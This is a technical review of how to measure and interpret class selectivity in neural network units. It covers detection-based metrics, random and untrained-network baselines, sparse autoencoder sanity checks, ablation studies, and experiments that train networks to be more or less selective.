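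This measure responds to the number of categories in the opposite way to the class selectivity index. Knauer and Rodner note that longer lists of concepts tend to lower the score, because every concept adds to the denominator. A unit that is equally surprising for two concepts can't score above 0.5 for either, however many concepts there are, so the measure is much better than the class selectivity index at exposing units selective for two concepts. However, ranks discard the amount of information. If no unit in the network carries much information about transport accidents, one of them still ranks first and gets the maximum surprisal for that concept. The mutual information should therefore be reported alongside the rank.

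### Treating a unit as a detector

Signal detection theory measures how well a response distinguishes one kind of event from everything else. To apply it to a unit, we choose a class and a threshold, and count an image as detected if the unit's activation exceeds the threshold. The hit rate, also called recall, is the fraction of the class's images that the unit detects. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of all other images that it detects. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that detects other images as often as images of the class.

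One option is to choose the threshold that maximises informedness. Another is to lower the threshold as far as possible while every detected image still belongs to the class, then report the recall, which is called recall at perfect precision. Recall at 95% precision allows 5% of the detected images to come from other classes, so it is less sensitive to a single mislabelled photograph.

The following table gives the measures for four invented units on a test set with ten classes of 1,000 images each. The graded unit is the one with means from 1.0 to 1.9.

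| Measure | Fires on all of one class | Fires equally on two classes | Fires on 5% of one class | Graded unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Entropy-based index | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Index of Rafegas and colleagues, top 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision, top 60 | 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.85 | 1 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 1 | about 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
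| Maximum informedness | 1 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 3.32 |

A threshold of 1.85 separates the graded unit's top class from all the others, so the unit detects that class perfectly, but it has the lowest class selectivity index of the four. The unit that fires on 5% of one class has the highest possible index and is nearly useless as a detector.

Informedness overrates the unit that responds to two classes, and increasingly so as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes of equal size, that unit would have a hit rate of 1, a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and an informedness of 0.999, even though half of the images it responds to belong to the wrong class. A false-alarm rate always needs to be interpreted alongside how common the class is.

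### The comparison by Gale and colleagues

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues applied several of these measures to the same units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They recorded its activations on 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly. This restriction means that when a unit is inactive on one of the photographs, the network must have used other units to recognise the object.

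The study sampled 233 channels from the last convolutional layer (conv5), and 2,738 units from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7, the two fully connected layers that follow it. For each unit, it computed precision among the top 60 images and the class selectivity index, which it calls class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS). It also computed recall at perfect and at 95% precision, informedness, and a strict criterion called localist selectivity, which a unit meets if every image of one class activates it more than any image of any other class. A separate test examined how people interpret images generated to excite the units.

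No hidden unit met the localist criterion. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, an earlier conference paper on AlexNet, had found the same. Precision and the class selectivity index suggested that many units were highly selective, but on the detection measures, the units that looked most selective had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. Gale and colleagues concluded that precision and the class selectivity index give misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. They found nothing close to the grandmother-cell units that earlier work had reported in recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time.

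The size of the dataset helps explain why such different results are possible. The photographs average about 722 per class, so the top 60 images cover only 8% of a typical class. A unit can have a precision of 1 on those images and respond weakly, or not at all, to the other 92% of the class. A unit can also have high informedness even though most of the images it detects are false alarms. With a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, its informedness is 0.94. But 1% of the photographs from other classes is about 7,200 images, while 95% of the class is about 690, so more than nine in ten of the images it detects would show something else.

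Gale and colleagues also constructed cases in which the class selectivity index is misleadingly high or low. A unit that responds to only one image scores 1.0. A unit with full precision can score as low as 0.06 if it responds substantially to everything and slightly more to one class. For example, if every image of one class gives an activation of 1.13 and every other image gives 1, the index is 0.06, although a threshold of 1.1 separates the class perfectly. They also computed the index for each unit's second-best class, which is a useful check because a unit that is truly selective for one class should score much lower there.

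To see whether the result held beyond AlexNet, they examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had described as object detectors, including bus detectors. The earlier work used network dissection, which compares where a unit is active with regions that people have labelled in the images. These units also had low hit rates and many false alarms when used to distinguish images with the object from images without it. Network dissection measures overlap within an image, so a unit may score well by responding to the right region in many images and still respond to other objects or miss many buses.

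### Was the index meant to identify detectors?

A defender of the class selectivity index can reply that it measures mean preference and was never meant to show that a unit detects a class reliably. A unit may respond more strongly to buses on average without responding to every bus. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is not a perfect measure of information content. They used it to compare whole networks and to test whether selective units matter more to the output than others, neither of which requires a unit to be a reliable detector. They also repeated their analyses with mutual information and found qualitatively similar results.

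The reply is right about that use of the index, but Morcos and colleagues also write that the index measures how well a direction discriminates between classes. Discrimination depends on the spread of the activations as well as their means. For example, one unit could have an activation of exactly 1 on every image of its preferred class and exactly 0.25 on all others. A second could have an activation of 10 on 10% of the preferred class and on 2.5% of the other images, and 0 otherwise. Both have means of 1 and 0.25, so both have an index of 0.6, but the informedness is 1 for the first unit and 0.075 for the second. Gale and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to any paper that uses a high index as evidence of discrimination, even if the paper never uses the word "detector".

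The index is also useful because it is differentiable, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the score smoothly and by a computable amount. Leavitt and Morcos chose it partly for this reason, since it let them add selectivity to the training objective. They used precision only as a check, because it is not differentiable: small changes in the weights alter it only when the list of top images changes. Penalising selectivity during training lowered both scores in ResNet18 and ResNet20. Rewarding it raised both in ResNet18, but in ResNet20 the two scores became less consistent when the reward was strong, possibly because more units fired on only a few images.

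They rejected measures that depend on whether the network classifies an image correctly, because they wanted to know how selectivity affects accuracy and such measures mix the two. The same objection would apply to Gale and colleagues' restriction to correctly classified images if it were used to compare networks of different accuracy. Each network would be scored on a different set of images, and the less accurate network would get an easier set.

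### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim about the unit | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| It responds more, on average, to one class than to the rest | Class selectivity index | Number of classes, second-highest class mean, fraction of images that activate the unit |
| It is silent on most classes | Entropy-based index | The class means |
| Its strongest responses come from one class | Precision | Length of the list, class size, treatment of ties |
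| It detects a class | Recall and precision at a stated threshold | Share of the class among all images |
| It carries information about the classes | Mutual information | How activations were binned, number of images |
| It stands out from other units for one concept | Surprisal-based selectivity | Mutual information, number of concepts |

The class selectivity index is adequate for testing whether a training method makes units more selective if both networks use the same labels, test images and nonlinearity, and the comparison leaves out dead units. The fraction of images that activate each unit should be similar in the two networks. If this fraction falls sharply as the index rises, recall will show whether the units have become better at recognising their classes or have only stopped responding to most images.

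## Comparing scores with chance and with untrained networks

Top-k energy share, participation ratio and class selectivity all come out well above their minimum even for features that reflect no learning. The largest tenth of a random vector's entries holds more than a tenth of its energy, and a unit that fires at random will still fire most on some class. To tell whether a reported score is high or low, we need to compare it with a null baseline, which is the score that such a feature gets by the same procedure.

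### What random weights score

If the 784 weights of a digit unit are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, their kurtosis is close to 3, so their effective support is about $n/3$, or 261 pixels. *Random matrix analysis of localization properties of Gene co-expression network* (2010) gives the equivalent result, $3/N$, for the inverse participation ratio. The exact average for Gaussian weights is $3/(n+2)$, and the difference matters for short vectors. For the nine weights of a 3 by 3 kernel, the exact average is 0.27 rather than 0.33, equivalent to using 3.7 weights rather than 3.

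For the top-decile share, we need the energy beyond the cut-off $t$ that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds in size 10% of the time, which is about 1.645. If $g$ is the Gaussian density,

$$S = \int_{|z|>t} z^2 g(z)\,dz = 2t\,g(t) + 0.1 \approx 0.34 + 0.10 = 0.44$$

Noise alone gives a top-decile share of 0.44, with a tenth of the pixels holding nearly half the energy, so a share of 0.44 is not evidence of concentration. Scores vary little between random units. With 784 weights, the standard deviation is about 0.015 for the top-decile share and 15 pixels for the effective support.

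The even 14 by 14 patch has a lower top-decile share than this noise, but its effective support of 196 pixels correctly identifies it as more concentrated. A wave running across the image is more spread out than noise on both measures, with a share of about 0.20 and an effective support of 523 pixels. Learned weights can therefore differ from noise in either direction, and a test only for unusually high concentration would miss the waves.

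### Choosing the random weights

The Gaussian values are the right baseline only if the weights would be Gaussian without learning. Many networks start from uniformly distributed weights, which are more even in size than Gaussian weights. Distributions with heavier tails than the Gaussian give more concentrated vectors.

| Independent weights drawn from | Top-decile share | Effective support, out of 784 |
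|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution centred on zero | 0.27 | 436 |
| Gaussian distribution | 0.44 | 261 |
| Laplace distribution (heavier tails) | 0.60 | 131 |

A trained unit with a share of 0.44 has become more concentrated if its network started from uniform weights, but not if it started from Gaussian weights. The simplest baseline is the unit's own initial weights. If those weren't saved, fresh draws from the same initialisation scheme also work.

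Neither localisation measure depends on the order of the vector's entries. Shuffling the entries, a common way to build a baseline elsewhere, therefore leaves the score unchanged and can't provide a baseline here. Shuffling pixels can provide one for measures that use position, such as the spread $R$ around the centre of the energy.

Shuffling weights among all the units of a layer can change the scores. It can show whether one unit is more concentrated than the layer's weights would make it by chance, but it can't show whether training localised the layer as a whole. For example, suppose every unit has equal weights on its own 36-pixel patch and zeros elsewhere. After the shuffle, each unit has about 36 nonzero weights in random places, so its effective support is still about 36. Drawing random weights from a distribution fitted to the trained weights has the same limitation, because the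 fitted distribution includes the heavy tails that training produced.

Shuffling works well, however, for the eigenvalue participation ratio. Reblitz-Richardson shuffled each dimension's activations across inputs independently, which preserves each dimension's variance but removes the correlations between dimensions. In four language models, the participation ratios at the control token just before the reply were only 4 to 8% of the shuffled values. This comparison is more informative than a fixed threshold. An earlier rule in the same research programme required a ratio of at least 30, but a sample of 64 inputs cannot give a ratio above 63, so a healthy representation could fail because the sample was small.

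A random baseline can also fail when one dimension dominates the activations. Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same covariance as the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, which have one such outlier dimension. Nearly all the random directions lined up with it, and the 95th percentile of their cosine similarity was 0.995, so no pair of learned directions could stand out. A localisation score would have a similar problem, because the random directions would put much of their energy on one dimension and make most learned directions look spread out by comparison. Standardising the dimensions first reduces the problem, and scoring a feature known to be localised shows whether the test can detect one.

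### When learning hides beneath the initial weights

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared trained weights with a Gaussian baseline. They computed the singular vectors of each weight matrix, which are the perpendicular input directions that the matrix stretches by different amounts. In a large random matrix, the entries of these vectors are close to Gaussian even if the weights are uniform, so a Gaussian baseline for the vectors is appropriate for both Gaussian and uniform initialisation.

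In a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10, most singular vectors of the second hidden layer were statistically indistinguishable from noise. Only those with the largest singular values differed. In other networks, including the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19, the inverse participation ratio also rose above the random level for the largest singular values.

A layer can learn something useful even if a comparison with noise does not detect it. Thamm and colleagues also trained a network in a "lazy" way that barely moved its weights. None of the singular vectors in its second hidden layer stood out from noise, yet the network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% under ordinary training. When they reset that layer to its initial weights, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 42.3%.

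Analysing the change in the weights during training can be more informative than analysing the final weights. For example, if a digit unit starts with Gaussian weights of variance 1 and training adds 1 to every weight in a 6 by 6 patch, the final weights have an effective support of about 258 pixels, which is well within the range of noise, while the change has an effective support of 36 pixels.

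### The largest of many noisy averages

The class selectivity index has a less obvious bias, which gives even a unit with no class preference an index above zero. Each class mean is computed from a finite number of images, so it includes some noise. Picking the highest mean favours classes whose noise happens to be positive.

Consider a unit that fires at random on 1% of images, always with the same activation, in a test set with 1,000 classes of 50 images. It fires on half an image per class on average. The chance of at least four firings in any one class is only about 0.0016, but with 1,000 classes, the chance that at least one of them reaches four is about 80%. The most likely maximum is exactly four. The preferred class then has a firing rate of 4/50, or 0.08, while the others average about 0.01, so the index is

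$$\frac{0.08 - 0.01}{0.08 + 0.01} \approx 0.78$$

On these images, the unit responds eight times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others, but a new set of images would probably give it a different preferred class. A maximum of three firings gives an index of 0.71, and five gives 0.82.

The bias depends on how often the unit fires, how many classes there are and how many images each class has. These are typical values for units that fire at random:

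| Fraction of images that activate the unit | 10 classes of 1,000 images | 1,000 classes of 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The bias is small for units that fire often on CIFAR-10 (middle column, test set sizes) and severe for units that rarely fire on ImageNet (right-hand column, standard validation set sizes). It is worst for sparse autoencoder features, many of which fire on far fewer than 1% of inputs.

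If training makes units fire less often, their class selectivity indices will rise even when they gain no preference for any class. Comparing each unit with a baseline that has the same firing rate avoids mistaking this rise for greater selectivity.

### Shuffled labels and split data

Shuffling the class labels among the images provides such a baseline. It keeps the unit's activations and the class sizes the same but removes any relation between activations and classes. After each shuffle, we find the preferred class again and recompute the index. For the randomly firing unit, the shuffled indices will mostly be 0.71, 0.78 or 0.82, so its score of 0.78 is unremarkable. If we kept the original preferred class instead, fewer than two shuffles in a thousand would match its four firings, and the unit would wrongly appear highly selective.

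*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a standard formula for turning such comparisons into a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the baseline is true:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of baseline scores at least as high as the observed score}}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of baseline draws. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 shuffles are just enough to get below 0.05, and 100 can reach 0.0099.

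Another remedy is to choose the preferred class on one half of the images and measure the unit's response to it on the other half. The noise that made the class look preferred does not carry over, so for a random unit the difference between the preferred class and the others is zero on average. The average index can still be far from zero, because the index is a ratio. In the example above, each class has 25 images in the second half, and the randomly firing unit has about a 78% chance of not firing on any image of its chosen class. Its index is then −1, and the average over many such units is about −0.64. To get an average of zero, we need to average the two means over the units before computing the ratio. Splitting also leaves fewer images for each step, although swapping the halves and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision.

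Testing many units brings back the problem of picking the highest of many noisy scores. In a layer of 512 units without any class preference, about 26 will have p-values below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so an uncorrected p-value has to be below about 0.0001, and getting a p-value that small requires more than 10,000 shuffles. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass.

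*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration of this problem. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found places in its brain that appeared to respond, because they had not corrected for the number of places tested. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. According to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive such a correction.

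### What survived in the tabular study

Knauer and Rodner derived the baseline for their surprisal-based selectivity mathematically instead of shuffling labels. If no unit prefers any concept, and the mutual information scores are independent and identically distributed, a unit's rank for a concept, as a fraction of all units, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its surprisal then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. With $C$ concepts, the selectivity follows a Beta$(1, C-1)$ distribution, and the probability of a value of at least $s$ is

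$$(1-s)^{C-1}$$

For each unit and concept, they took the smaller of the p-values for surprisal and selectivity. They then multiplied it by $2NC$, the number of tests for $N$ units and $C$ concepts, and capped the result at 1. Their four prediction tasks gave these results for the pair that best combined the two scores:

| Prediction task | Concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
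| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

A selectivity of 0.53 is close to what the best of so many pairs would reach by chance. The p-value of 0.89 fits the formula if the test used 16 diagnosis codes, fewer than the 24 that the paper lists at this level. With 2,304 units and 16 codes, the highest selectivity expected by chance is about 0.50.

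The unit with the highest possible surprisal, 7.74, did not pass because surprisal can never be significant under this correction. Even the top-ranked unit has an uncorrected p-value of $1/N$, and multiplying this by $2NC$ gives $2C$, which is always above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result.

They also note that their independence assumption ignores the structure of the network's layers and the relations between diagnosis codes. Units in the same layer often carry similar information, and a unit that ranks highly for one code may be likely to rank highly for a related one. The two significant results are therefore evidence only against a baseline of independent scores. Showing that training produced the selectivity would require a comparison with an untrained copy of the model.

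### Selective cells in networks that never learned

A unit can pass a shuffled-label test without having learned anything. In *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, Sederberg and Nemenman (2019) simulated untrained networks of excitatory and inhibitory cells in which each pair had a 20% chance of being connected. The networks received irregular pulses at an average rate of either 8 or 16 per second. Sederberg and Nemenman adjusted the pulse strength so that average activity was the same at both rates.

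Each cell's selectivity was the probability that its activity was higher on a random fast trial than on a random slow one, which is 0.5 for a cell with no preference. A cell counted as selective if its value fell outside the middle 95% of values from shuffled trial labels, so about 5% of cells should count as selective by chance. Across 14 networks, an average of 36% of excitatory and 35% of inhibitory cells were selective, and the proportion in individual networks ranged from 14% to 82%.

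These cells do respond differently to the two rates, so shuffling would not remove them as false positives. Random connections give each cell a different mixture of inputs, and some mixtures happen to depend on the pulse rate. The preferences were weak, differing from 0.5 by 0.04 on average, but experiments on rodents had reported similar differences of 0.05 to 0.08. When Sederberg and Nemenman changed the rates to 10 and 20 pulses per second, an average of 22% of cells gained or lost their selectivity.

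Comparing a unit's score with scores from shuffled labels tests whether its response is related to the labels, and comparing it with scores from an untrained copy of the network tests whether training produced that relationship. A paper that claims its training method creates selective units needs the second comparison. It should also report how large the preferences are, since even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant with enough images.

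### Randomising different parts of a network

An untrained copy has the same architecture as the trained network but random weights. Copies differ, so it is best to score several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested whether a simple classifier could read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of each layer of BERT, and compared the results with those from 100 random copies. The classifier did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but on no layer were its results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. The words of a review already reveal much of its sentiment, and random layers preserve some of this information.

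Other baselines randomise less. Keeping the trained word embeddings (the input vectors for each word) and randomising the later layers tests what those layers add. A partly trained checkpoint can show when a property appeared. Rotating a layer's activations at random preserves their information but mixes the units, so it tests whether the units are more selective than arbitrary directions in the same layer. Rotation usually produces negative values, so this comparison needs the difference in means divided by the standard deviation rather than the class selectivity index.

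### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the untrained-network test to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each model:

- the trained model
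- the model at the start of training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the original word embeddings
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared.

A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, using text that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether the activating tokens in other examples were marked correctly. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored near chance. The randomised versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, and the gap between trained and randomised versions was narrower in larger models.

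The control helps explain the result. A random network still gives each token a consistent starting vector, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to particular tokens. One feature from a randomised model fired on the word "small" and another on "tasks". These features are easy to describe, but the network did not have to learn anything to produce them. They disappeared in the control, where tokens no longer had consistent vectors.

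Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained model from the randomised ones by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features from the randomised models tended to concentrate on one or a few tokens. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens that still fitted one description. A score that rewarded concentration on few tokens would therefore have rated the randomised models' features more highly.

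This shows that a high average interpretability score is not enough to establish that the features reflect learned computation. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that the result does not show that autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Its features had an average automated interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

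This baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its energy in a learned direction, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when each feature fires, which the interpretability score depends on.

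A stricter version froze the encoder's directions at random values and trained only the autoencoder's firing thresholds and decoder. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so the interpretability score detects much of what the encoder learns.

A test using the single best feature for a given concept, such as positive sentiment, separated the autoencoders less well. At one sparsity setting, the best features identified concepts with 70% accuracy in the ordinary autoencoder and 65% in the one with the random encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 features will match a concept by chance. The fair baseline is therefore the best feature from a random dictionary of the same size. Choosing the feature on one half of the data and testing it on the other would not remove the advantage of a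 large dictionary, because a random direction in a trained model's activations can have a real correlation with a concept.

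## Testing whether selective units matter to the network

A class selectivity index describes a unit's responses, but their effect on the network's output depends on what later layers do with them. A unit that fires only on 3s contributes nothing if its outgoing weights are all zero. Switching off one unit at a time can also hide a unit's effect if another unit duplicates it. Suppose two identical units each add 2 to the network's score for "3", nothing else adds to that score, and the highest score for any other digit is 1. Switching off either unit leaves the score for "3" at 2, so the network still answers correctly and each unit looks unnecessary, but switching off both makes the network get every 3 wrong.

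An unselective unit can also be essential. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives an example with two units and two classes. Each unit is on for half the images in each class, and an image belongs to the second class when exactly one unit is on. Each unit has the same mean activation for both classes, so its class selectivity index and its mutual information with the class are zero. Either unit alone predicts the class no better than guessing, but the pair determines the class of every image.

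Units in early layers are often important without being class-selective, because they detect edges and textures that many classes share. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing units highly selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

### Switching units off

To ablate a unit, researchers fix its activation at a constant, usually zero or the unit's average activation, and measure how much worse the network performs. Morcos and colleagues found that using the average did more damage than using zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10, even though the average keeps the input to the next layer at its usual level. Amjad and colleagues found the opposite in a few of their networks, so a paper should state which constant it used.

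Removing one unit at a time can't show that a unit matters if it has a duplicate. Removing a growing set of units eventually removes all the copies, but the damage measured for each unit then depends on the order of removal. In the example with two identical units, all the damage appears when the second one is removed, whichever unit that is.

Morcos and colleagues found signs of such copying in networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. Networks that memorised random labels lost little accuracy until the fraction of removed units passed the fraction dropped in training, and then got worse much faster than networks trained on true labels. The researchers had expected this, because a network can withstand dropout by making just enough copies.

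### Selectivity and importance in trained networks

Morcos and colleagues then tested whether selective units matter more than others. Their networks were a fully connected one for the MNIST digits, a convolutional one with 11 layers for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet with 50 layers for ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time and compared the increase in the network's error on test images with the unit's class selectivity index.

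On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Removing highly selective channels from the ImageNet network did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of importance, and suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful.

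Amjad and colleagues re-examined this by removing growing sets of units from fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They ranked the units by several scores, including their own measure of selectivity:

$$\max_{y} \sum_{t} P(t \mid y)\,\log\frac{P(t \mid y)}{P(t)}$$

Here $y$ is a class and $t$ records only whether the unit is on or off. The score is high if the unit behaves very differently on one class than on images in general. With ten equally common classes, a unit that fires on all images of one class and no others scores 3.32 bits, while a unit that fires on 5% of one class and no others scores 0.10 bits. The class selectivity index gives both units the maximum score of 1.

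When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a network together, neither selectivity nor mutual information reliably identified the important ones, in line with the earlier result. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the highest-scoring units generally did the most damage, at least in networks with ReLU units. The results differ because units in the first layer had low scores even though all later layers depended on them, while units in the second layer had high scores but many near-duplicates. Pooling the layers therefore made low-scoring units look more important. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

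Simpson's paradox can't be the whole explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also found a negative relationship within early layers. Batch normalisation may have contributed, since their convolutional networks used it and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it. The different selectivity measures may also have contributed.

Inactive units can strengthen the correlation within a layer. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of 250 units were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify images, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. A score can therefore predict which removals matter in this layer just by separating inactive units from active ones. In the fourth layer, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring units to disable the network,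 although 100 of them were enough for full accuracy. The ranking identified useful units there, but not which of them were redundant.

### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy is a poor test of a unit that serves only one class. With 365 equally common classes, misclassifying every image of one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*.

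One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. These two classes account for about half of the overall drop. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

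The damage to the worst-hit class is the largest of 365 noisy differences, so removing even an unimportant unit would appear to damage some class. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random and removed one of the resulting directions at a time. Removing real units did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing random directions.

Removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class but less damage overall. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38% of units in networks it was not trained on, compared with about 0.3% for uniform guessing. Selectivity therefore partly predicts which class depends on a unit.

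Measuring damage by class resolves part of the disagreement with Morcos and colleagues, but more so for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so removing a unit that was essential to one class could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which an ablation test would easily detect.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar mixture, in which some units are important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none. A layer's average selectivity does not show how many units of each kind the layer has.

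### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it was built around. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. Their networks minimised

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_u$$

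The first term is the usual classification error, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. The second term averages $SI_u$, the class selectivity index of unit $u$, within each of the $L$ convolutional layers and then across layers, so that wide layers do not dominate. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. The average excludes the output layer because its units have to be class-selective.

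Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks at each setting. The main experiment used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Without the extra term, mean selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.57%. With $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12, but accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the ordinary network. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy by increasing amounts.

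Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not improve, but they also lost little accuracy:

| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | None detected |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5-fold | None detected |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
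| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest reward tested, $\alpha = 0.1$, and to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. The decline was steeper in ResNet20, and further analyses ruled out its dead units as the reason.

The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in two ways. They first compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and other invertible linear changes. If the penalty had only rotated the representation, penalised networks would have been as similar to ordinary networks as they were to each other, but they were less similar. Leavitt and Morcos then searched each layer for the weighted sum of activations with the highest selectivity.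 This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Selective directions therefore remained close to the output, even in networks whose units had low selectivity scores.

### Corrupted and adversarial images

*On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested the same networks on images with naturalistic corruptions. Penalising selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images by up to 4 points. Some of this gain might reflect better accuracy on clean images, so Leavitt and Morcos also divided accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. This ratio still improved for 12 of the 15 types of corruption with ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, and for 15 of 19 types with ResNet20 on CIFAR-10.

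Adversarial images gave the opposite result. These images contain small changes, calculated from the network's gradients, that are designed to cause a mistake. Networks with lower selectivity were more vulnerable to them, and their outputs were also more sensitive to small input changes in general. A training method that lowers selectivity may therefore look beneficial or harmful depending on the test.

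To explain the vulnerability of low-selectivity networks to adversarial attacks, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance in a layer's activations. Early layers of low-selectivity networks needed more directions, and adversarial changes spread over more directions than ordinary corruptions did. They suggest that more units take part consistently in such networks, which gives an attacker more units to exploit. The measurements fit this explanation, but they are correlations and do not establish that the extra directions cause the vulnerability.

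### Selectivity in the first epoch

It is unclear why networks learn so much selectivity if they can do without it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked the selectivity index as ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all parts of the network during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and intermediate layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

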